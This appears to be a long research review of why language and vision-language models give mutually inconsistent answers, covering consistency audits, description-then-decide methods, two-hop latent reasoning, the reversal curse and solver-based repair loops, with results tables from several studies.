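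A model's general tendency to repeat answers can explain how both results hold. Removing the randomness from a model's choice of tokens makes it give the same answer 50 times to nearly every question. This raises agreement to almost 100% without adding to the model's knowledge. Models also differ in how strongly their training makes them favor one answer. This tendency is roughly constant within a model, so differences in agreement between questions can reflect its knowledge of each subject. Differences in agreement between two models reflect both their knowledge and their tendency to repeat answers. Ding suggests that training after the initial learning from text may have made GPT-4.1 more repetitive, but didn't test this.

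The small difference in accuracy doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was the worse model. In a smaller rerun that gave both models the same prompt, each got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 was again more repeatable. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most repeatable, with 94% agreement, but got 58% right, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of only two or three questions. The evidence indicates that higher agreement didn't come with higher accuracy, but not that it came with lower accuracy.

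Some of the agreement also came from the letters of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models avoided option D regardless of its content. A model with such a habit can give the same answer to a question 50 times and still change it when the options are reordered.

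Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. Of the 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10. Ding estimated that they would match on about a third of the 15 by chance, given which letters they tended to choose. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions, but the models may also share misconceptions.

### The consistency dilemma

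At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig reported tests in which ten models judged whether their own output had a requested property, across 491 concepts. They compared the scores with how often the models repeated known medical mistakes. These mistakes came from an existing collection of realistic patient cases in which doctors had confirmed a model's error. In one typical case, a model gives broadly sound advice about how urgent a symptom is but leaves out the warning signs that should send the patient to a hospital.

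More consistent models also repeated more of these known mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on a standard medical exam. In their statistical model, an increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raises the odds of a mistake by about 12%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because a model that checks its own work is also easier to build into an automated system if it applies concepts the same way each time.

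As in Ding's audit, the pattern appears only between models. Mancoridis and Hitzig analyzed 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept. When they compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient for consistency fell from 1.116 to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model was neither more nor less likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which it agreed with itself most, so this study doesn't reproduce the useful relationship that Wu and colleagues found within models. However, Wu and colleagues measured how stable a model's answer to one question was, while Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged 12 tests of how a model judges its own output.

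The evidence for a conflict between being consistent and being right is limited. The comparison involves only ten models, and other differences between them could explain the association. Leaving out one of the 12 tests also weakened it substantially. In that test, a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, so a model that readily accepts incomplete explanations might both score high on consistency and miss the warnings a patient needs. If so, the association reflects that particular tendency, and there may be no general conflict.

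The results from Ding and from Mancoridis and Hitzig are reasons not to choose between models by their consistency scores. The evidence better supports using consistency to judge answers from a single model. Disagreement among those answers is a reasonable sign that a person should check them, but agreement isn't enough reason to skip the check.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Consistency is most appealing as a measure when nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes how to use it in such cases. For example, a model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A tester can see that these answers are inconsistent without knowing who will win, because Argentina can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

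A consistency test needs a rule for how the true answers to related questions must relate to each other. Fluri and colleagues applied such rules to three kinds of task, including chess and bail decisions. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board should not change its evaluation. They tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people and was expected to give equivalent boards the same evaluation. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. They also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail at first but approved it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

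The third task was forecasting. The table shows how often GPT-4's forecasts broke a rule by a wide margin. For example, the probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and a total above 120% counted as a wide margin. The last column shows the results when GPT-4 had to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-4 answering the opposite question too |
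|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewordings get the same forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction largely fixed the problem it was aimed at, but the other two rates didn't improve. They rose slightly, though with sets of 104 and 51 questions the increases may be due to chance. Still, a good score on one rule doesn't show that a model would pass another. These results are for models from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest.

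A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, so a consistency test can give a minimum number of errors without an answer key. Suppose a model answers 100 separate sets of five questions, and 30 sets contain a contradiction. At least 30 of its 500 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 94%. The test can't establish a minimum accuracy, because all 500 answers could be wrong.

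Inconsistent answers prove an error only if the rule they break is valid. If two supposed rewordings describe slightly different events, different forecasts for them may both be right. Fluri and colleagues therefore preferred rules that always hold, even though this meant finding fewer errors, and checked their rewordings by hand.

Answers to philosophical questions are harder to check, because experts disagree and no future event will settle them. In a LessWrong post, Caspar Oesterheld asks whether consistency could measure competence in philosophy, and perhaps eventually become a goal for training. People who disagree about a philosophical theory can still agree on how its claims are related. For example, if a theory implies a certain choice in a thought experiment, a model should be at least as confident in the choice as in the theory.

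Oesterheld's preliminary experiment tested only rewordings. Models rated critiques of arguments, and Oesterheld used 398 rewordings to measure how much the average rating changed when a critique's wording changed slightly but its meaning stayed the same. Oesterheld wanted to find out whether models that gave steadier ratings were also better at the original task of ranking the critiques by quality.

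| Comparison | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors |
|---|---|
| 32 models, without one outlier | 0.38 |
| The same models with the outlier | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 Nano with 116 different prompts | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with 105 different prompts | 0.03 |

The correlations are positive but weak. Even a correlation of 0.38 means one measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other, and the result for Claude Haiku 3 is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. A reader of the post pointed out that more capable models tend to be more consistent, which may explain much of the correlation across models. That objection doesn't apply to the GPT-5 Nano result, where only the prompt changes, and this result is closer to what training would do. It suggests prompts that make this model more consistent also tend to make it slightly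 better at judging critiques.

A model could also become more consistent without judging any better. If it gave every critique the same rating, its ratings would never change with the wording. Oesterheld therefore divided the inconsistency by how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, so that a model would gain nothing from uniform ratings. But Oesterheld acknowledges that a model can still improve its score without judging any better if it gives many ratings of 0 and 1, because this increases the overall variation.

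## At what step does a correct description fail to reach the answer?

Suppose a photograph shows a white frisbee and a red dress, and a model says that they are the same color. The mistake could arise in four ways:

- The model never extracted one of the colors from the image.
- It extracted both colors, but they had no influence on its answer.
- It used both colors but failed to compare them.
- It has a general tendency to answer "same", which outweighed what the image shows.

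These causes can overlap. For example, the colors might have no influence because the model tends to answer "same". Researchers have found evidence for all four, but in different models and tasks. Small vision-language models often name two colors correctly and still compare them wrongly. Some much larger models fail at an earlier step. They misjudge the layout of a scene, but reason about it almost perfectly when given its coordinates.

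### Naming two colors, then comparing them

The frisbee and the dress come from *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, November 2026), a study of eight models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families, with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Wu and Latecki used 670 questions about photographs, each asking whether two things have the same color or material. They put each question to the models directly, then asked about each object in a separate query ("What is the color of the frisbee?") that didn't mention the comparison. A simple program compared the two replies, counting identical words as "same" and anything else as "different".

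The models got 1,679 of the 5,360 direct answers wrong. Comparing their descriptions gave the right answer in 1,113 of those cases (66.3%), but gave the wrong answer in 283 cases where the direct answer had been right.

The program can reach the right answer even when a description is wrong. If a model calls the white frisbee yellow and the red dress red, the program still concludes that the colors differ. For 600 of the questions, Wu and Latecki could check the descriptions against human annotations of the objects. Both descriptions matched the annotations in 71.6% of the corrected answers, which is about 47% of all the wrong direct answers to those questions. A match required the exact word, so the true share is probably a little higher. So in roughly half of their mistakes, the models could name both colors or materials when asked about them separately.

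### A preference for "same" or "different"

The models' direct answers were heavily biased, five of the eight toward "different" and three toward "same". Qwen3.5 was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. InternVL3.5 had the opposite bias and was right about 51.8% of the pairs that differed and 76.2% of those that matched. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, because about three quarters of the pairs differed and a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 75%. Qwen3.5 had the strongest bias and also the highest accuracy on these questions, at 79.1%.

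Wu and Latecki also asked about every pair twice, once whether the colors or materials were the same and once whether they were different. On average, a model gave contradictory answers ("yes" to both questions or "no" to both) for 31.4% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model, did so for 91.6%, and without it the average falls to 22.8%.

Qwen3.5 contradicted itself on only 5.7% of the pairs, so it had no strong preference for the word "yes" or "no". It usually judged a pair to be different however the question was worded, possibly because it had a stricter standard of sameness. Two brown objects may have visibly different shades, but the word "brown" fits both. The answer key is based on one-word annotations, so a method that compares words has an advantage.

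Two checks suggest this is at most part of the explanation. One of the researchers relabeled 120 of the questions whose answers the method changed, without knowing the original labels or the models' answers. The estimated gain in accuracy was 11.0 points with the new labels and 10.5 with the old ones. In computer-generated scenes, where every object's properties are known exactly, the method raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on comparisons from 81.3% to 99.5%.

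### A clearer view barely helps

Showing the models a clearer view of the objects barely helped, which suggests that trouble making them out was not the main problem. For the same 600 questions, Wu and Latecki cut out the two objects, enlarged them and showed them side by side. Average accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Drawing boxes around the objects in the original photograph lowered it by 5.3 points. Marks alone also hardly helped most of the models in the test on photographs with several cars.

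Comparing the models' descriptions of the original photograph raised accuracy by 15.6 points, to 83.8%. Having the models describe the enlarged objects instead added only another 2.3 points.

### Giving the descriptions back

Wu and Latecki put a model's two descriptions into the prompt and asked the original question again, once with the photograph, once with a plain gray image in its place, and once with no image. The table covers seven models and only the questions for which a model had described both objects. The models' direct answers to these questions were 73.2% correct.

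| Shown with the descriptions | Followed them when they agreed with the direct answer | Followed them when they disagreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 92.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| A gray image | 97.9% | 96.8% | 86.3% |
| No image | 99.7% | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Without an image, the models followed their descriptions 99.7% of the time overall. This is expected, because they had no other information, but it shows that they could compare two words. The test with the gray image shows that the content of the photograph mattered more than having an image in the prompt.

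With the photograph present, models that departed from their descriptions replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. The descriptions might have been wrong in some cases, but if the models had mainly been correcting errors, their accuracy would have risen above 88.1%, and it was 8.2 points lower. They also departed from the descriptions 7.8% of the time when the descriptions supported their direct answer, so some departures probably came from instability alone.

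Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when a model decides with the image in its input. The experiment supports that conclusion for these models but doesn't show how the image causes the bias. LLaVA-1.5, which the table leaves out, had a different problem. Its answers matched its own descriptions only 58.2% of the time without an image, so it often failed to compare two words in its prompt.

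### Describing with the image, deciding without it

Wu and Latecki turned these findings into a method called D³. The model describes each object in a separate query. Then either the model or a fixed rule compares the descriptions without the image. Finally, the method averages the result with the direct answer:

p(y) = ½ p_direct(y) + ½ p_descriptions(y)

When a fixed rule compares the descriptions, it gives its answer a probability of 1, so averaging that answer with a less certain direct answer never changes the result. The direct answer then matters only when a description is missing. Averaging can help when the model compares the descriptions itself. In a test of which attribute belongs to which object, direct answers were 94.8% correct, decisions from descriptions 93.8%, and the two combined 96.0%.

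On a larger set of 957 comparison questions, D³ raised the eight models' average accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model about four times their size, scored 82.8% when it answered directly. In Wu and Latecki's tests, D³ improved every model on all ten benchmarks. But the descriptions for questions about position and depth came from another model or a geometric tool, so some of the gains reflect better information. All 849 errors left on the 670 color and material questions came from wrong or missing descriptions.

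The method suits questions that can be answered from one short description of each object. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) gives an example where it would fail. A model correctly says that the only yellow star is in the lower left of an image and is then asked how many green objects are in that quarter. The first answer contains nothing about green objects, so the model needs the image again. Longer descriptions may not solve this, because the models' captions of whole photographs mentioned both relevant objects in only 34% to 51% of cases.

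Wu and Latecki did not test any frontier models. D³ raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 6 to 8 points on three benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. But this is weak evidence about whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra has the same problem.

### When large models misread the layout

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested large commercial models and found that they failed at an earlier step. In one computer-generated scene, the question is whether a pink cube could pass between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap only 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. On the ground, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said it wouldn't.

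Dan designed the test so that the flat picture suggests the right answer for exactly half of the statements. At low reasoning effort, the three models were 76% to 86% accurate overall, but 18 to 37 points less accurate when the picture was misleading than when it suggested the right answer. On one set, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the picture suggested the right answer and 61.0% when it didn't. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, all three models scored 99% to 100%.

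The models could therefore reason about the layout but not recover it from the picture. When Dan asked them to draw the scene from above, they mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but made the distances too short. Deciding from descriptions alone wouldn't fix these errors, because the descriptions would be wrong. A layout is also harder to describe than a color, because it requires accurate distances rather than a single word.

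### Information inside the model that doesn't reach the answer

A model that misdescribes a scene may still have the correct information in its internal states, the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small program trained to predict a property such as color or position from those numbers. In two small open models, Dan found that a probe could recover the objects' positions about as well from the internal states as from exact pixel measurements. Yet the models' own maps kept only 25% and 31% of the true ratio of depth to width. Much of the error in these models therefore comes from failing to use layout information they have already extracted. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5 because the companies don't release the weights.

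*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made an influential early case for this explanation. Many vision-language models combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, with a language model that produces the answer. On tasks such as judging depth, Fu and colleagues compared open models' answers with what could be read directly from the models' encoders. The complete models did much worse, often close to chance. The visual information remained present throughout the network, and training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connection between them. The paper therefore identifies the language model as the main bottleneck.

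In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with 7 to 72 billion weights pictures of things in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered with the color shown and sometimes with the usual color, "yellow" for the banana. Their internal states differed from those for a yellow banana by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong, and the color shown was about equally easy to read from the early layers in both cases.

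To test whether these states affect the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the states for the unusual image with those for the ordinary one partway through the network. In the nine models tested this way, 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the unusual color to the usual one. The states can therefore determine the answer, which makes it more puzzling that they sometimes don't. Adjusting the states to favor the image raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points. Model size helped much more, with the image outweighing the usual color in 58% of cases for the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL2 and 87% for the 26-billion version.

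*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that information a model holds but doesn't use explains only some of the errors. The study used an existing collection that pairs ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited versions. When it gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe found strong evidence of the correct count in its middle layers 49.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the 7-billion-weight version. In the remaining cases, the model may never have encoded the change.

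Even where a probe succeeds, the information may be in a form that the rest of the model can't use. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models are better able to use it when they have a name for the thing. Models did much better with things they could name than with things they couldn't, although their internal states held enough information in both cases. Teaching them made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This may partly explain why D³ works, since it turns each object into a word before the comparison.

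Directing a model to the right part of an image sometimes helps too. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that highlighting the relevant regions improved accuracy in four model families. In Wu and Latecki's test, however, drawing boxes lowered accuracy. Highlighting probably helps most when the model has trouble finding a detail, rather than comparing two objects the question already names.

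### Combining several judgments

A model can also use each piece of information correctly on its own but fail when a question needs several at once. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (*From Perception to Integration*, 2026) tested four open models on separate judgments about color, number, position and partly hidden shapes. With reasoning turned off, the models averaged 87% to 91%. The models then had to combine all four skills to say which side of a picture contained more red circles when some shapes were partly covered. Their average accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

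Some of this drop comes from small errors adding up. If the combined question required each judgment only once, and the models guessed whenever a judgment failed, independent errors would lower accuracy to about 80%. The pictures contain many shapes, and misreading one can change the count, so the expected score is lower still. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from combining the judgments. When the models reasoned before answering, average accuracy rose to 75.5%, though one of the four did slightly worse.

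### Two facts the model already knows

Questions about well-known facts avoid this problem, because a model may know each fact almost perfectly. Researchers call "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" a two-hop question, because a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Such questions are interesting when the model must answer immediately, without writing down the name that connects the two facts.

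Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught GPT-4o and three smaller models invented facts, such as who a character called Russ had married and where that person was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance. They did succeed without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact learned in the original training. Models can therefore combine facts internally, but only under some conditions.

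One suspected cause was the order in which a model's layers store facts. A model processes text through its layers from first to last. If an early layer stores Lennon's marriage and a later one stores who performed "Imagine", the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife. If this were the only cause, the model should still answer about half of the questions correctly, because their facts would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the two facts in the right order of layers, and it still failed.

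*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation, based on a small eight-layer model trained on artificial facts. When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers found the connecting name, but the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had not learned to do for facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The model always failed when the second step used such a fact, but it succeeded when that fact had also been the second step of a two-hop question in training. Running the same layers twice let the model use its lookup process for both steps, and it then succeeded on all types of question.

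Large models may not complete the steps in order. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), information about a later step can become available before an earlier step is complete, because the surrounding words already make some facts more likely. This may be one reason success varies so much with the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

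Newer commercial models do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The last two scores come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300, which gives a model more computation without any written reasoning. Without the counting, those scores fell to 17% and 46%. Gemini's reasoning can't be fully switched off, so Greenblatt marked any reply that showed reasoning as wrong, and estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its score.

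Claude Opus 4.5 provides the clearest evidence that combining facts is a separate difficulty from knowing them. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason first. When it had to answer immediately, it scored lower on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which got 31%. Lack of knowledge can explain almost none of that drop.

More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions immediately, though it still does badly on some. But ordinary training doesn't automatically produce this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. The models could repeat a stated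 year at least 99.1% of the time, but when they had to work out one person's year from another's, the best model was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage over guessing.

Questions about pictures can also be two-hop questions. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues point out in *Too Late to Recall* that a model has to recognize what a picture shows before it can recall facts about it. Many vision-language models are worse at recalling facts about things in pictures than their base language models are when asked in text.

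### Facts learned in only one direction

A model trained on the sentence "Ada Lind is the mayor of Varno" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer "Who is the mayor of Varno?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in a paper at the 2024 machine learning conference ICLR. As *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) summarizes the problem, models trained on "A is B" may fail to answer "B is A".

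One explanation is that training adjusts a model's weights to predict each word from the words before it. The sentence about Ada Lind strengthens the link from her name to Varno, but it doesn't train the model to produce her name after the word "Varno". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that if the training data contain only the forward relation, the weights that would store the reverse relation stay at zero. Those weights therefore don't favor the right name over any other.

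This result depends on the training method and the data, so it isn't a limit on all language models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text, in which the reversal curse is weaker. It also warns against testing for the curse by swapping two names. "Every spaniel is a dog" doesn't imply that every dog is a spaniel, so a model that rejects the reversed sentence is right.

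The reversal curse concerns facts learned in training, so it can't explain a contradiction about a chart in the prompt. Even for learned facts, the curse doesn't always produce a contradiction. A model that identifies Ada Lind as the mayor of Varno contradicts itself if it later names someone else as mayor, but not if it answers "I don't know."

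## Do reasoning, shared context or logical checks remove the contradictions?

Some remedies change how a model reaches a single answer, by letting it reason first or by asking it the same question many times. Others show the model its earlier answers, use an outside program to check all the answers together, or change how the model is trained. In a 2026 comparison on the same questions, an outside check worked far better than letting the model reason or asking it repeatedly.

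### Reasoning before the answer

Chain of thought should help most with deduction, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if A sold 40 units and B sold 55, then B sold more. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation of a fact. If B's sales jumped in June, a price cut might explain it, but so might a competitor running out of stock. A model contradicts itself if it says in one conversation that a price cut caused the jump and in another that B's price never changed.

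In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions covering deduction, abduction and induction (generalizing from examples). Each model answered under six configurations, which differed in the standing instructions or in whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Chain of thought reduced contradictions on the deductive pairs but increased them on the abductive ones, even when both questions in a pair used the same configuration. Changing the configuration between the two questions roughly doubled the overall contradiction rate, and chain of thought made abductive answers more sensitive to such changes.

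A likely reason is that valid deductive steps all lead to the same conclusion, whereas a chain of thought can build a good case for any of several explanations. A model may also revise the premises as it reasons. In an example from *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model and a version of it trained on abduction both replaced implausible premises with real-world knowledge, while a version trained on deduction kept the premises as given. If a model revises the premises differently in two conversations, its answers may contradict each other.

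Even where chain of thought helps, the gain can be small. In the tests by Salla and colleagues, it raised set-level consistency by four percentage points in each of five models, from an average of 52% to 56%. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. If errors were independent, the accuracy gain alone would raise the share of five-question sets answered entirely correctly by about 7.5 points, so there is no sign that reasoning made the answers fit together better. All five models also became slightly worse at recognizing questions that the material left open.

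### Voting on each question separately

Majority voting over samples can leave a set of answers inconsistent, as with the three rankings of the products. Suppose a tester asks for B's sales in 20 conversations and asks in 20 others whether A, at 40 units, outsold B. For B's sales, the answer is 55 in 13 conversations and 35 in the other 7. For the comparison, the answer is yes in 12 and no in 8. Voting returns "55" and "yes", which contradict each other. Taking more samples would make that result more certain, because each is the model's most common answer.

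Salla and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and chose among them by vote. This gave the highest accuracy of any method they tried, averaging 83%, but only 59% of the sets were consistent. They also describe a variant that discards answers that conflict with earlier commitments before the vote, but they report no results for it.

### Letting the model see its earlier answers

Salla and colleagues also describe a shared-conversation baseline, in which each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers, but they report no results for it. The study therefore doesn't show how this baseline compares with the other methods.

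Consistency gained this way may not make the answers more accurate, as the legal cases showed when GPT-5.4 answered all six questions in a single request. Suppose a model misreads A's 40 units as 60 but reads B's 55 correctly. If those readings are in the conversation when it is asked which sold more, it will probably say A. In a separate query, it might have compared the bars directly and correctly answered B. The shared conversation then replaces a contradiction with a second error, and the user loses the only sign that something was wrong.

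### Checking the set with a solver

The main method that Salla and colleagues tested has a logic solver check each new answer against the earlier ones. Their benchmark has 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling, access control and diagnosis, with about five related questions per set. The method works as a loop:

1. The model answers a question and translates its answer into a logical formula.
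2. The solver checks whether the formula can be true together with the case file and all earlier commitments.
3. If it can't, the solver picks out a group of commitments that conflict, known as an unsat core.
4. The model receives the conflicting commitments and proposes a repair. It can change the new answer, weaken its formula or withdraw an earlier answer. The loop accepts the repair only if the solver finds no remaining conflict.

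After two failed attempts, the loop changes the new answer to "unknown". If several repairs work, it uses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers.

One of their examples concerns room bookings; the numbers here are invented. In the case file, Room 1 holds ten people, and meetings A and B, with six and seven people, both take place there. The file doesn't specify whether the meetings may overlap. The model answers the second question that they may, and the fifth that the room always stays within its capacity. Overlapping meetings would put 13 people in the room, so the solver finds a conflict when it adds the fifth answer. The unsat core contains the second and fifth answers, so the model can leave the other three alone.

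The solver can detect that the two answers conflict, but not which one to change. According to the paper, the loop changes the earlier answer, about the overlap, to "unknown", even though changing the fifth answer would have been the smaller repair under the loop's own rule of sparing earlier answers. That rule favors whichever answer came first, but an earlier answer is no more likely to be right than a later one.

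The table shows averages for the five models, with DeepSeek-R1's consistency in a separate column. The other four models were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. "Check only" means the loop changes a conflicting answer to "unknown" without trying to repair it.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Consistent sets, DeepSeek-R1 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 77% | 52% | 56% | 1.0 |
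| Chain of thought | 81% | 56% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Voting over 20 samples | 83% | 59% | 63% | 2.7 |
| Check only | 79% | 84% | 88% | 1.3 |
| Check and repair | 82% | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |

Check and repair gave consistent answers in 91% of the sets, compared with 59% for voting. Voting was slightly more accurate, so accuracy can't explain the solver's advantage. Detecting conflicts through checking alone accounts for 32 of the 39 points gained. Repair added 4 points when the model tried again, and 3 more when it also saw which commitments conflicted.

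### What the solver can miss

The score depends on the same translations as the loop. If the model translates its fifth answer as a statement about a different room, the solver finds no conflict, and the final results also count the set as consistent. Salla and colleagues say that every faulty translation they found led to an "unknown". That is safe when the solver can't parse a formula, but the solver can't detect a mistranslation that it can parse. Their check of the translations is also unclear, because they describe a sample of 100 cases with 8 failures, but their figures for the four subject areas add up to 160 cases with 12 failures.

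In a lighter test on all eight models, checking alone raised DeepSeek-R1's consistency from 62% to 92%, but its share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%, which is also hard to explain. If the loop made those extra sets consistent by changing at least one answer in each to "unknown", about 6% of all answers should have changed. Qwen2.5-72B had a similar gain in consistency, and its share of "unknown" answers didn't rise. Salla and colleagues cite the stable share as evidence that the models weren't avoiding questions, but they don't explain how it fits with correcting answers by changing them to "unknown".

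Other outside checks, such as Consistency-Guided Decoding, use a language model instead of a solver. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) shows a model its earlier labels for a statement and its negation, warns that they may be inconsistent, and asks for a final label. The prompt includes the rule that if the statement is true, its negation must be false, but the model may still break that rule, whereas a solver applies it every time. Some questions don't need a solver, as when a model described each object without deciding and a fixed rule then compared the two color words.

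### Earlier belief stores

*BeliefBank* (2021) checked a language model's answers against each other without changing the model. It stored the answers in a separate memory, where a constraint solver changed those that clashed with others. It also included relevant stored answers in later prompts. If the memory contained that eagles are birds and that birds lay eggs, the system could correct the model's answer that eagles don't lay eggs. This improved both accuracy and consistency, but people had to supply the rules linking the answers.

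*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that removed the need for handwritten rules. A second model estimated whether each pair of answers agreed or conflicted, and confident, well-supported answers overrode weaker ones. But checking pairs misses contradictions that involve three or more answers, like the one about the bar chart.

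REFLEX, from 2023, had the model write statements for and against each possible answer and how they were connected. A solver then looked for the combination with the fewest contradictions. The loop by Salla and colleagues also splits this work between a model and a solver. The main difference is that it checks answers against a case file, so the premises are fixed and only the answers can change.

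### Larger models and more training

Some ordinary improvements to a model also make it more consistent. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* found that further training on code and mathematics helped models keep to a chosen answer as the conversation grew longer, but increasing model size alone did not.

An earlier study, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), asked OpenAI's models to continue a number sequence that had several valid continuations, then asked separately for the formula behind it. Agreement between the two answers improved rapidly from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This suggested that consistency grows quickly with scale, but the models also differed in their training, so the improvement doesn't show that size was the cause.

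Extra training on code and mathematics can't replace checking what a model's answers imply, because the model can stick to its choice and still draw a wrong inference from it.

Training that rewards only correct final answers can make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compares this training with a method that also ranks groups of responses on criteria beyond correctness. Models trained with either method answered 44.7% of 510 open-ended problems correctly. The written reasoning didn't match the answer in 14.7% of cases when training rewarded only correctness, compared with 2.7% when it included the ranking.

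### Rewarding answers that agree

Standard training usually scores each reply separately. A model that reads A as 40 and B as 55 gets credit for both readings and loses credit if it says that A sold more, but it receives no extra penalty for the contradiction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training should also score related answers together. One of their proposals is to maximize

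L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ does on individual replies, and λ sets how much consistency counts. E is the average over the model's possible replies. The function φ takes a set of questions x and answers y, and in the simplest case returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. For the chart, readings of 40 and 55 followed by "A sold more" would score −1. Readings of 60 and 45 followed by the same answer would score 0, although all three answers are wrong. A model could also score 0 by never giving a definite answer, so Pres and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary objective as well.

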